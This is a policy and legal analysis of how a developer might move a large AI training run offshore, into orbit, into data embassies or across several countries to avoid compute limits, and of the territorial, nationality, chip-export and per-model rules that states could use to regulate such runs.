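Nobody is known to have trained a large model on a ship. In October 2023 Del Complex, a self-described "alternate reality corporation", announced a barge in international waters with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and called it a "sovereign nation state". Vice's *Is a Rogue AI Company Training Powerful AI on a Barge* found that the barge, which the artist Sterling Crispin had promoted, was fake and that Del Complex was not a real AI company. Even a real barge with that many chips would have needed about 289 days to perform 10^26 FLOP.

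### HavenCo

An attempt to run computers beyond the reach of national law began in 2000 on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied it in the 1960s and declared it a principality. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) traces Sealand's claim to independence partly to a misreading of a 1968 judgment. A British court acquitted Bates of firearms charges because the platform was outside territorial waters, which were then three miles wide. But the judge decided only that the Firearms Act did not apply there, and added that Parliament could have made it cover British subjects anywhere.

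Britain extended its territorial sea to 12 miles in 1987, which put Sealand inside it long before the first servers arrived. Courts elsewhere had also sided with coastal states. In 1969 an Italian court upheld an order against the "Republic of Rose Island", a 400-square-metre platform about seven miles off the coast.

Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, two programmers who distrusted government control of the internet, founded HavenCo to host data on Sealand that would be illegal elsewhere or that customers wanted to keep from courts. They predicted that revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year. HavenCo got about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. The firm that supplied its cable connection to England went bankrupt, which led to a two-month outage. HavenCo replaced the cable with a satellite link that carried 128 kilobits per second. Sending a trillion-parameter model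 ashore at that speed would take about four years. Lackey estimated that hosting on Sealand cost ten times as much as on land.

Britain never had to raid Sealand, the platform that housed HavenCo's servers. HavenCo's customers found that moving their data there did not put them beyond the law, because a court could order a company within its jurisdiction to produce the records and punish it for refusing. Gambling sites that wanted to take payments in a country had to incorporate there, and then usually rented servers there too.

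HavenCo also fell out with its host. In 2002 the Bates family turned away a customer who wanted to stream films, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act against Sealand. That November, HavenCo and the family agreed that Sealand would take over the company and restructure its debts. Lackey says the family broke the agreement within days, shut him out and kept computers he had left behind. Roy's son Michael disputes this account and says he too put a lot into HavenCo for almost no return. Sealand had no independent court where Lackey could bring his complaint, and Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because it had too little law rather than too much.

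Some of HavenCo's problems would matter less to an AI developer. A training run serves no customers and can work with a slow connection, since someone can carry the finished model ashore on a few hard drives. But the developer would have far more property at risk. Firm F's chips would cost about $975 million at the $30,000 per chip that Vice gives for the H100. Few investors would leave that much hardware on a platform where the only court is the owner.

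### Satellites and the state of registry

The main rules for satellites come from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the leading space powers have joined. Article VI makes each party internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of private companies. This is unusually strict, because a state is not normally responsible for everything its companies do. The article also requires the "appropriate" state to authorise and continuously supervise these space activities. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and over anyone aboard, while it is in space.

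A satellite's owner has fewer states to choose from than a shipowner. Under a 1975 convention, only a launching state may register a satellite, meaning a state that launches it or arranges the launch, or whose territory or facilities the launch uses. Several states may qualify, but only one can register the satellite. A company could look for a lenient state to arrange its launch, but it would still need a launch licence from the country with the rocket.

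The treaty does not define "national activities" or specify which state is "appropriate". If a company in one state owns a subsidiary in another and the subsidiary buys a launch in a third, all three states may have duties under Article VI. That makes it hard to escape regulation entirely, but each government may assume that another is supervising the company.

Unlike a ship, a satellite never comes into port, and inspectors cannot visit it to see what its chips are being used for, so enforcement depends on its operator's presence on the ground. The operator has offices, bank accounts and ground stations, and it needs permission to use radio frequencies. The state of registry can also order the operator to shut the satellite down.

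A law limited to national territory would still not cover a satellite, because Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming any part of outer space. Congress addressed this problem for patents in 1990, and an invention made or used on a space object under US jurisdiction or control now generally counts as made or used in the United States. A statute on training runs could include a similar clause.

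### How much computing is in orbit

Orbital data centers were still tiny in late 2026. The American company Starcloud launched its first satellite in November 2025 with a single H100, the first data center chip of its class in orbit. *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company has since trained a model in space and run a version of Google's Gemini there. At the rate assumed for Firm F's run, one H100 would need about 7,900 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

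Starcloud has booked launches in 2027 for two more satellites of 8 kilowatts each, which together could power about 22 H100s. They will run trained models for customers, including US government agencies. The company eventually plans to operate 88,000 satellites totaling 20 gigawatts, but it has not secured the rockets to launch them.

SpaceX has larger plans. Griessel (2026), in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*, reports that it aims to launch its first computing satellites in 2027, each with an average of about 120 kilowatts for computing. Powering Firm F's chips would take about 190 of these satellites, and they would need very fast links to work together on one model. Removing the heat is also difficult, although Elon Musk says SpaceX already knows how to do it.

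Both companies have asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate their satellites, so neither seems to be using orbit to escape American law.

### Data embassies

After cyberattacks in 2007 knocked out banks, newspapers and government websites, Estonia set up the first data embassy as a backup for its government. In 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to store critical government data in a data center there. According to *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026), a summary of research by the lawyer Mando Rachovitsa, a treaty between the two countries gives the data center diplomatic status. Luxembourg's officials therefore can't enter and search it without Estonia's consent.

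Monaco made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg in 2021. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* describes how the idea became a business. Bahrain passed a data embassy law in 2018 and offered to host other countries' data, and Saudi Arabia later made a similar offer. The article also questions how independent such sites are, because even Estonia relied on foreign technology companies. American export rules still apply to the chips inside a data embassy, even if the host country sets aside its own law.

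Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would extend the data embassy model to private companies. The draft defines a hub as a whole data center or a physically isolated, clearly marked section of one, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) outlines three kinds of hub.

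| Hub | Who runs it | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A guest government | The guest country's |
| Extended | An authorised company, for itself or for others | The guest country's |
| Virtual | A local service provider | The law of the designated foreign state where the customer is domiciled |

A private hub needs an agreement between the two governments and, according to Bird & Bird's *KSA*, comes with extensive privileges. In a virtual hub, the foreign state's courts could order the disclosure or preservation of a customer's data. Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders, but could intervene if this threatened the kingdom's vital interests.

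The consultation closed on 14 May 2025, but the government has not enacted the law, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. Internet Policy Review still called it a draft in August 2026. Despite its title, the draft contains no rules on AI models.

### Whose territory is a data embassy?

A data embassy remains the host country's territory, just as an ordinary embassy does. Diplomatic status keeps the host's officials out of a building but does not make it foreign territory. In *Radwan v Radwan*, a 1972 English case, a husband had divorced his wife by declaration inside the Egyptian consulate in London and argued that the divorce had taken place in Egypt. The court held that it had taken place in England.

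Under an AI agreement that applies by territory, a training run in a data embassy would therefore count as taking place on the host's territory. If the host had joined the agreement, it would have to stop the run, and its promise to the guest not to enter would not excuse it to the other parties. According to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, the Saudi draft makes the guest country responsible for a private hub's compliance with international law. Such a clause can settle blame between the host and the guest, but it can't release the host from its obligations to the other parties.

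If the guest had joined the agreement but the host had not, the agreement would not cover the run. The guest's law would apply inside the building, but the run would not be on the guest's territory, so the guest would not have to stop it.

The drafters could close this gap by covering any place under a party's "jurisdiction or control", a phrase already used in the Biological Weapons Convention. This would include ships and satellites on a party's register. Inspectors would need separate access rights. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party with a facility on the territory of a state that is not a party must do everything necessary to get inspectors in.

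### Firm F at sea, in orbit and in a hub

If Firm F moved its chips to a ship registered in State B, only B could ordinarily stop the run on the high seas, and State A would have to wait until the ship or its engineers entered A's territory. If F used satellites, A would have a good case that operating them was one of A's own "national activities", which it must authorise and supervise wherever the satellites were launched.

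A virtual hub in State C could leave F worse off than an ordinary data center there. If C had a law like the Saudi draft and had designated State A, F's data would come under A's law because F is domiciled in A. C's officials would also help enforce A's court orders. F would do better to have its subsidiary sign the contract, because the data would then come under State B's law if C had designated B.

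## States outside the agreement and laws that block foreign rules

A data hub on the Saudi model would give a foreign court's orders some force inside the host country, but few hosts offer a similar arrangement. State A may make it a crime to commission an unlicensed training run in State C, but under the rule in the *Lotus* case, A's police need C's consent to search the data center or arrest anyone there.

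States occasionally ignore this rule. In 1990 men working for the US Drug Enforcement Administration kidnapped Humberto Álvarez Machaín, a Mexican doctor, and flew him to Texas. The US Supreme Court held in 1992 that American courts could still try him, but the trial judge acquitted him for lack of evidence. Mexico protested and put new limits on the agency's work there. A state that seized engineers abroad in this way would probably get no help from the host country in later cases.

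### Enforcement from home

A state can fine a foreign company that has assets or does business there. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay almost $9 billion over dollar transfers it made for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Losing access to the dollar system would have cost it far more. A data center operator faces similar pressure from the threat of losing American chips.

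To get evidence from abroad, governments use mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks a second state to question witnesses or collect records under that second state's law. The second state can refuse or take years to answer. The first state can avoid the request if a company in its own territory controls the records. Since 2018, the US CLOUD Act has required American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it.

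Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of Huawei, in December 2018 at American request. She argued that Canada had no comparable sanctions on Iran. A judge ruled against her in May 2020 because the United States accused her of deceiving a bank, and fraud is a crime in Canada. She went home in September 2021 after a deal with American prosecutors. Unlicensed training is unlikely to be a crime in a state outside an AI agreement, but lying to a bank or a chip supplier about the training may well be.

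### The EU Blocking Statute and the Telekom case

A host state can go further than refusing help and pass a blocking statute, which forbids people to obey the foreign rule. The Dutch court in the *Sensor* case did something similar for a single contract. *Interpreting an unsatisfactory EU Blocking Statute* recounts that the EU adopted its Blocking Statute in 1996 in response to US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, which also restricted trade by companies outside the United States.

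The EU Blocking Statute applies to the foreign laws listed in its annex. European courts do not recognise foreign rulings that enforce those laws, according to Willkie's *European Court of Justice issues judgment interpreting EU Blocking Statute* (2022). Article 5 forbids EU companies and individuals from complying with them unless the European Commission grants an exemption, and another article lets those who suffer losses sue for damages. The annex covers American sanctions on Cuba and Iran but not chip export controls, so a European cloud company can obey those controls without breaking the statute. The EU could change this by adding the controls to the list.

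The leading case concerns Deutsche Telekom, which supplied telephone and internet services to the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. In November 2018 the United States restored sanctions that threatened foreign companies dealing with the bank. Telekom ended the contracts less than two weeks later, according to Plesner's *First ruling on the EU Blocking Statute against US secondary sanctions* (2021). A Hamburg court ordered it to keep the services running until the ordinary notice periods expired. The bank then argued that the termination itself was invalid.

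Telekom stood to lose much more in the United States than in Germany. About half of its group's revenue came from American business, while the maximum German fine for breaking the Blocking Statute was €500,000. Courthouse News reported that the Hamburg judges who referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice doubted that a damages claim or a possible exemption made up for the risk of loss.

In December 2021 the Court of Justice held that the ban applies even if no American official has ordered the company to do anything. A company may normally end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was complying with the sanctions, it has to prove that it had a different reason. If it can't, a national court can cancel the termination under certain conditions, as Agence Europe's *EU blocking statute can be invoked in civil proceedings* explains. The main condition is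 that cancelling must not impose disproportionate losses on the company, and a company that never asked for an exemption has a weaker case.

This gives a way out to companies with large American businesses, which are the ones most likely to obey American law. Many European companies left Iran despite the statute. The French oil company Total gave up a large Iranian gas project in August 2018, the same month the EU updated its list.

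A blocking law can still help a company in a foreign court, because a company whose government forbids compliance can't obey both countries' laws. The London reinsurers of 1993 could obey both. Even with a blocking law, a judge may rule against the company.

### China's blocking rules

China's Ministry of Commerce issued its blocking rules in January 2021. They cover foreign measures that improperly restrict Chinese parties from normal business with third countries, according to Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction*. Nobody has to disregard a foreign measure until the ministry issues an order against it, and the ministry issued no such orders for more than five years.

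The first order came on 2 May 2026 and prohibits anyone in China from implementing US sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026*. A Chinese bank that serves one of these refineries is now in much the same position as Telekom. It may lose access to dollars if it keeps the refinery's account, but it breaks Chinese law if it closes the account because of the sanctions.

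China had already widened its rules in April, when the State Council, its cabinet, issued a regulation on foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or the rights of its citizens and organisations (Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026)). The regulation provides for civil claims, a "malicious entity list" and injunctions against enforcing such measures, according to China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations to Systematize Framework Against Foreign Extraterritorial Overreach* (2026). It leaves several key terms undefined, which makes it harder to reconcile Chinese and foreign requirements, according to Debevoise's *China's new blocking and supply chain regulations* (2026).

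These rules could matter for rented chips. The 2021 rules would not obviously cover an American refusal to sell chips to a buyer in China, because no third country is involved. They are a better fit for the American rental rule of November 2026, which limits what a Malaysian data center may do for a Chinese customer. China could order companies on its territory to disregard that rule, but a Malaysian operator would have little reason to comply unless it had business in China. A second State Council regulation limits information gathering on Chinese supply chains, which may make it harder for operators to trace who owns their Chinese customers.

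### Trade limits on states that stay out

A treaty can't bind a state that has not joined, so drafters have tried to put non-members at a disadvantage. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Article 4 banned parties from importing the main chemicals from non-parties from 1990 and from exporting to them from 1993. A non-party could avoid these bans if the parties found that it was fully complying with the protocol's limits. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

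The trade limits were only part of the reason. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply and money from a special fund, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Article 4 also required the parties to study a ban on products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a banned solvent. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule. Since 2000 its parties may not trade with non-parties in a group of chemicals that includes thiodiglycol, which Frans van Anraat sold to Iraq in the 1980s. For some less dangerous chemicals, the buyer's government must certify the use. Even so, Egypt and North Korea have not signed the convention and Israel has not ratified it. These governments evidently care more about their security concerns than about losing access to some industrial chemicals. Syria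 joined in 2013 only after a nerve gas attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering, works without a treaty. It assesses countries whether or not they are members and puts those with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Banks then treat customers from those countries as riskier. The IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

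*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of countries complying with the FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. It adds that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so nobody can be sure how much crime the lists prevent. A country could pass every law needed to leave the list but enforce few of them.

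### What AI proposals would do to non-parties

Trager and colleagues want to apply the FATF's approach to AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose governments properly regulate civilian AI. One possible standard would require licences for models above 10^24 FLOP and for data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would restrict trade with uncertified countries.

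*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a much stricter treaty, drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Firm F's run is about a hundred times that size.

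A US bill takes a similar approach through national law. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States until Congress passes new protections, and would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June 2026 with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

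| In a state that stays out | Certification scheme | Superintelligence treaty | US moratorium bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Certified states may refuse to export them | Parties presume refusal; the state may not own or operate AI chips | Ban on exports for AI data centers or large-scale AI |
| Companies | Products that rely on uncertified AI lose access to certified markets | Possible sanctions, with sabotage or force as a last resort | The same export ban covers any person there |
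| Researchers | No separate rule | Parties may not help with prohibited research; possible visa bans | No rule |

The superintelligence treaty has the broadest chip controls. Article VI makes refusal the default for sales of AI chips and the machines that make them. It also requires authorisation to sell non-parties any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, which includes many ordinary phone and computer chips. A developer in a non-party state could still rent AI chips inside the coalition, where inspectors would monitor their use. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could end this access if necessary.

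The draft agreement includes an informal arrangement for Taiwan, where TSMC is based. Taiwan would probably not be a party because its status is disputed, but it could declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it has done for nuclear material without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points to a narrower idea, Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", and quotes a description of it as a non-proliferation treaty for the most advanced AI chips.

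The moratorium bill has a serious drafting problem. It requires foreign laws to be "comparable" to a list of protections that the United States has not yet enacted, but the export ban would start at once. The list also goes well beyond safety to include sharing the gains of AI with workers, keeping electricity bills down and giving local communities a veto over data centers. Hardly any country, including close allies, could meet these requirements on the first day, and the bill has no licence for exceptions. The bill also would not stop foreign developers from renting chips in existing American data centers.

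Even a narrower test would be hard to apply. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the jurisdictions cover similar subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Only the European Union and South Korea combine a definition based on the model itself with a numerical trigger. An official judging whether Brazil's rules are comparable to Japan's would have to compare different kinds of law, and could easily decide on diplomatic grounds instead.

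The certification scheme relies on controlling access to markets as well as chips. A certified country would refuse goods if any AI used in their supply chain came from an uncertified country. This would be hard to enforce because a customs officer can't tell which model helped design a car part. The parties to the Montreal Protocol found a similar ban, on products made with ozone-depleting chemicals, unworkable. A ban on AI services from uncertified countries would be easier to enforce.

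Trager and colleagues also suggest making these trade limits a condition of certification. Governments usually have to find the political will to punish a violator, and each would prefer to leave the burden to others. Under this condition, a government that kept trading with a violator would lose its own certificate, so avoiding enforcement would take effort.

Article VIII of the superintelligence treaty forbids parties to assist prohibited research by funding, hosting, teaching or providing tools. The article deals directly with relocation. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments must stop the part that happens in its jurisdiction if it is a party to the treaty. The treaty would offer asylum to whistleblowers, which might attract engineers from a secret project in a non-party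 state. It encourages parties to spy on non-parties but does not require them to.

### Coercion, rival blocs and independent supply

The first objection is that these schemes coerce states that never agreed to them. The superintelligence treaty's Executive Council would initially include only the United States and China, each with a veto, so a country like Indonesia would have to accept rules it did not write or lose most of its chips. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that members would get security and supervised access to AI in return. Trager and colleagues propose giving less advanced states seats on the governing board and offering to monitor companies for governments that lack the staff to do it.

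States may generally decline to sell their technology, and trade law has exceptions for safety and security. Trager and colleagues think trade limits would probably pass the World Trade Organization's necessity test if they followed agreed international standards and reduced the risk. But a limit that punished rivals while sparing allies with equally weak rules would be harder to defend.

Article XII of the draft treaty allows cyberattacks and military strikes on AI projects in non-party states, and justifies them as self-defence. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but a training run falls well short of that. The parties could promise not to treat such a strike as aggression, but they could not waive the rights of the state they attacked. Scher and colleagues argue that states would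 use force anyway if they were frightened enough, and that written conditions might restrain them. The draft requires strikes to be necessary and proportionate, with a public explanation and a review afterwards. These conditions would give some protection against abuse, but they would not make a strike lawful.

A second objection is that trade limits may split the world into rival blocs. Trager and colleagues accept that a small club of like-minded states could start faster but would have less legitimacy among other states. They also warn that if a key market left a scheme with compulsory enforcement, other states might follow. States outside the scheme could then trade chips and AI services with each other under looser rules.

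States that can't buy chips also have more reason to make their own. In the 1960s the United States delayed the sale of a powerful computer to France's nuclear weapons programme. Partly in response, France launched a state plan in 1966 to build a national computer industry. The plan mostly failed commercially, but France still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968. China has put much more money into replacing American chips, and Huawei's AI processors are one result.

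Advanced chips are much harder to copy than a 1960s computer, especially if the embargo also covers the machines that make them. Letting outsiders rent supervised chips also gives them less reason to build their own factories. But both points depend on every major supplier joining the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. If China stayed out, it could supply other states outside the agreement. If both countries joined, the remaining states would have few places to buy chips, and most would probably join too.

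### What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had not agreed to any limit on AI training. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). President Trump said he would leave advanced AI regulation "exactly where it is", and his trade representative reported no specific new AI developments (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

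Trump and Xi went slightly further in Shenzhen on 19 November, agreeing to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how this would work. Washington had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting, so the two countries are still using chip supply mainly against each other rather than jointly against states with weak rules.

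State C risks little at present by hosting Firm F's run. If State A's agreement cut off chips to non-parties, C could keep the machines in its data centers but would struggle to replace them. C could respond with a blocking statute that forbade the operator to hand over F's records. If State D ordered the operator to disclose them, the operator would have to break one country's law or the other's.

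## One relocated training run tested against every rule

Firm F, its engineers and its customers are in State A. Its subsidiary in State B rents 32,500 H100 chips in State C from an operator based in State D. The chips are for an unlicensed training run just over the limit of 10^26 FLOP. Each legal ground for regulating the run depends on one of these facts, most of which F can change.

| Ground | Which state can use it | Fact it depends on | Who can enforce it | How it fails |
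|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | C | The chips run in C | C's officials, who can enter the building | C has no limit, or wants the project |
| People | A | The engineers are nationals of A | A's police, when the engineers are at home | F hires foreigners, or the engineers stay away |
| Companies | A, through F; B, through the subsidiary | F has its headquarters in A and directs the subsidiary | A's courts and regulators, against F's managers and money | F gives up control, or leaves A entirely |
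| Chips | United States | American technology went into the chips | The US Commerce Department, by cutting off supplies | The chips contain no such technology, or the operator needs no more of them |
| Rented computing | D; also the United States, if F is Chinese | The operator has its headquarters in D | D's regulators, through the operator | F changes operator or buys its own machines |
| Market | A, and any other state where F has customers | People buy or use the model there | That state's regulators, against sellers and users | F keeps the model for itself |

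A state in the table still needs a statute that covers the run, and it must act quickly because F will finish in ninety days. Three states can act within days if they know about the run: C can switch off the power, D can order the operator to end F's access, and A can order F's managers to stop. A prosecution or a sales ban would probably come after F had its model.

### Changing one fact at a time

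If the engineers are locals of State B, A can no longer prosecute them as its nationals. B can prosecute them, but it has little reason to. A can still act against F. If A's statute covers assistance, A can also act against the managers from A who hired the engineers. The other grounds don't depend on who the engineers are.

A joint venture is harder for A to regulate. If F keeps 49 percent of the subsidiary and a company from B buys the other 51 percent, the subsidiary no longer counts as F's under a 50 percent ownership test. It still does under a test of actual control if F directs the run. A could also avoid the question by forbidding F to commission, finance or staff an unlicensed run, since F is in A whatever share it holds. If the partner takes over the decisions, F is only an investor, and A would need a rule on foreign investment. In either case, any engineers from A are subject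 to A's criminal law.

With Chinese-made chips, F would need about 40,600 Huawei Ascend 910Cs, assuming they ran at four fifths of an H100's speed in practice as well as on paper. The United States would lose its claim unless it could show that the chips were made with American technology. China could attach conditions to its exports, and the other states' grounds would not change.

A sales ban does not apply if F never sells the model. A ban on use would still cover F's offices in A, so F would have to use the model abroad. A could still punish F for commissioning the run. States whose only connection with a developer is its customers lose the most, and the EU is in that position with many foreign developers.

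Enforcement suffers most if A itself ordered the move. A's authority over F, the engineers and the market remains valid, but no official in A will use it, as was the case with the German army at Lipetsk. The other parties can accuse A of a breach if the agreement covers runs a party commissions abroad. To stop the run, they need C, D or the United States to act. If C is a willing partner and D is indifferent, only the American claim over the chips is left, and an embargo on new chips would not stop a ninety-day run on machines already in the building.

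### How one run can use distant sites

F could also spread the run over several countries. The usual method is to divide the training data. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and uses its own share of the data to work out how the model's weights should change. The sites then combine their changes so that the copies stay alike. In conventional training they do this after every step, which requires far faster links than an ordinary internet connection.

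A large company can build those links. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, models a run on 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The run would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 500 times the limit in F's case. The network would add less than 1 percent to construction costs and at most five days to a hundred-day run. Google had already split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

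The alternative is to combine the changes less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, M sites start with the same weights, θ, and each trains alone for a fixed number of steps. If the sites finish with weights θ₁ to θ_M, the new shared weights are

θ_new = θ − α × average of (θ − θ₁), …, (θ − θ_M),

where α sets the size of the update. With α = 1, this is simply the average of the sites' weights. Google's version also carries over some momentum from earlier updates, which improves the model.

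Sites that combine their work every 500 steps, instead of after every step, send one five-hundredth of the data with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) describes a newer version in which a central synchronizer merges updates without waiting for slow or broken sites. Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four US regions. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can manage. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, the method averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, against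 64.4 percent for conventional training.

Groups without data centers of their own have trained models over the public internet, but on a much smaller scale. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens. By that formula, the model that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, call the largest of its kind took

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP,

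or about 0.5 percent of the limit in F's case. It performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, a Meta model from 2023. In July 2026 Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, described an 8.6-billion-parameter model that 330 contributors had trained in 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards. That run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP and was 63 percent as efficient as a conventional H100 cluster.

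Epoch AI found that internet runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for the largest conventional runs. It still doubts that they will catch up this decade, because their organisers would have to assemble an enormous number of chips. But internet runs are much closer to a fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP than to the frontier. If the twentyfold growth continued from Covenant-72B, an internet run would pass the limit in less than two years. That is a big assumption, since the network behind Covenant-72B would have needed about three and a half years for such a run at its late-2025 speed.

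### Firm F in four countries

F has no engineering reason to split its run. Its chips draw about 23 megawatts, while Prometheus, the cluster behind Meta's Muse models, is on the scale of a gigawatt (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026, *Inside Prometheus*). Larger developers may have to split their runs, because clusters of 100,000 or more accelerators are outgrowing single data centers (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*). A regulator could reasonably find a split suspicious at F's size but not at ten times that size.

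Suppose F puts 8,125 chips in each of four countries, all of which have joined the agreement. Each country hosts about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of the run. If each statute counts only the computing on that country's own soil, F breaks none of them. Each operator could also correctly conclude from its bills that F had not exceeded the limit on its machines. It rents F about 17.6 million chip-hours, and H100s would need at least 28 million to perform 10^26 operations on 16-bit numbers.

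Each of the four countries could instead count the whole of any run that takes place partly on its territory. They would have a sound legal basis for this, as they do for cross-border fraud, but each would need evidence from the other three. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this kind of splitting "compute structuring", by analogy with how money launderers split transactions to stay below reporting thresholds. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that detection will be difficult unless cloud providers share information. It cites INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run whose sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and notes that developers can vary the interval to hide the pattern.

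State A is better placed than the four hosts, because F's managers must know about every site to coordinate them. A can question the managers and demand F's records without asking any other government for help.

### What a limit should count

The result can depend entirely on what the limit counts. F's 32,500 chips have a total processing performance (TPP) of

32,500 × 15,840 = 514.8 million,

about 43 times the American threshold of 12 million for data centers with Chinese customers. If F divided the chips as evenly as possible between 43 sites, no site would have more than 756 chips, or 11.98 million TPP, which is just under the threshold. The table applies that threshold to the first three units as if F were Chinese, and the agreement's limit of 10^26 FLOP to the fourth.

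| Unit | What the regulator adds up | F's run at 43 sites | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per site | Chips at one data center | Just under the threshold | Developers can add sites |
| Linked sites | Chips at all sites that work as a unit | 43 times the threshold | The regulator has to prove the link |
| Per developer | Chips that a company and its affiliates use anywhere | 43 times the threshold | Separate companies can pool their chips |
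| Per model | All the operations that went into one model | 1 percent over the limit | The regulator needs records from every site |

A per-site limit is the easiest to enforce because one operator has all the records and an inspector can count the machines. It was reasonable when a large training run needed one large building.

Counting linked sites works well when someone sells the link as a product. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a service that presents two data centers 83 km apart as one cluster, which would almost certainly count as linked under the American rule. Sites that only exchange updates every half hour or so are harder to classify. They keep copies of the same model but may not share resources or balance workloads, which the rule's definition also includes. F could also connect sites belonging to different operators, none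 of whom knew about the others. The chip seller might then lack the knowledge that the rule requires.

A limit per developer avoids arguments about networks but brings back the ownership tests, so F's 49 percent joint venture might not count as part of F. It would also cover a company with dozens of small, unrelated projects. The developer may also be hard to identify. In the Agora run, each contributor held only one part of the model. But Pluralis, the company behind the project, ran the services that admitted contributors and saved the model's progress. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through Cloudflare, an American company. A state could regulate those companies even if it could not find every contributor.

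A limit per model comes closest to what the agreement is for, because it applies however many sites or companies took part. It needs a rule for models that one company trains and another continues to train, which California's SB 53 partly supplies by counting retraining. The best design probably combines this limit with a duty on operators to report large customers and the other sites their machines work with. Reports from several countries could then be used to add up the computing used in the run.

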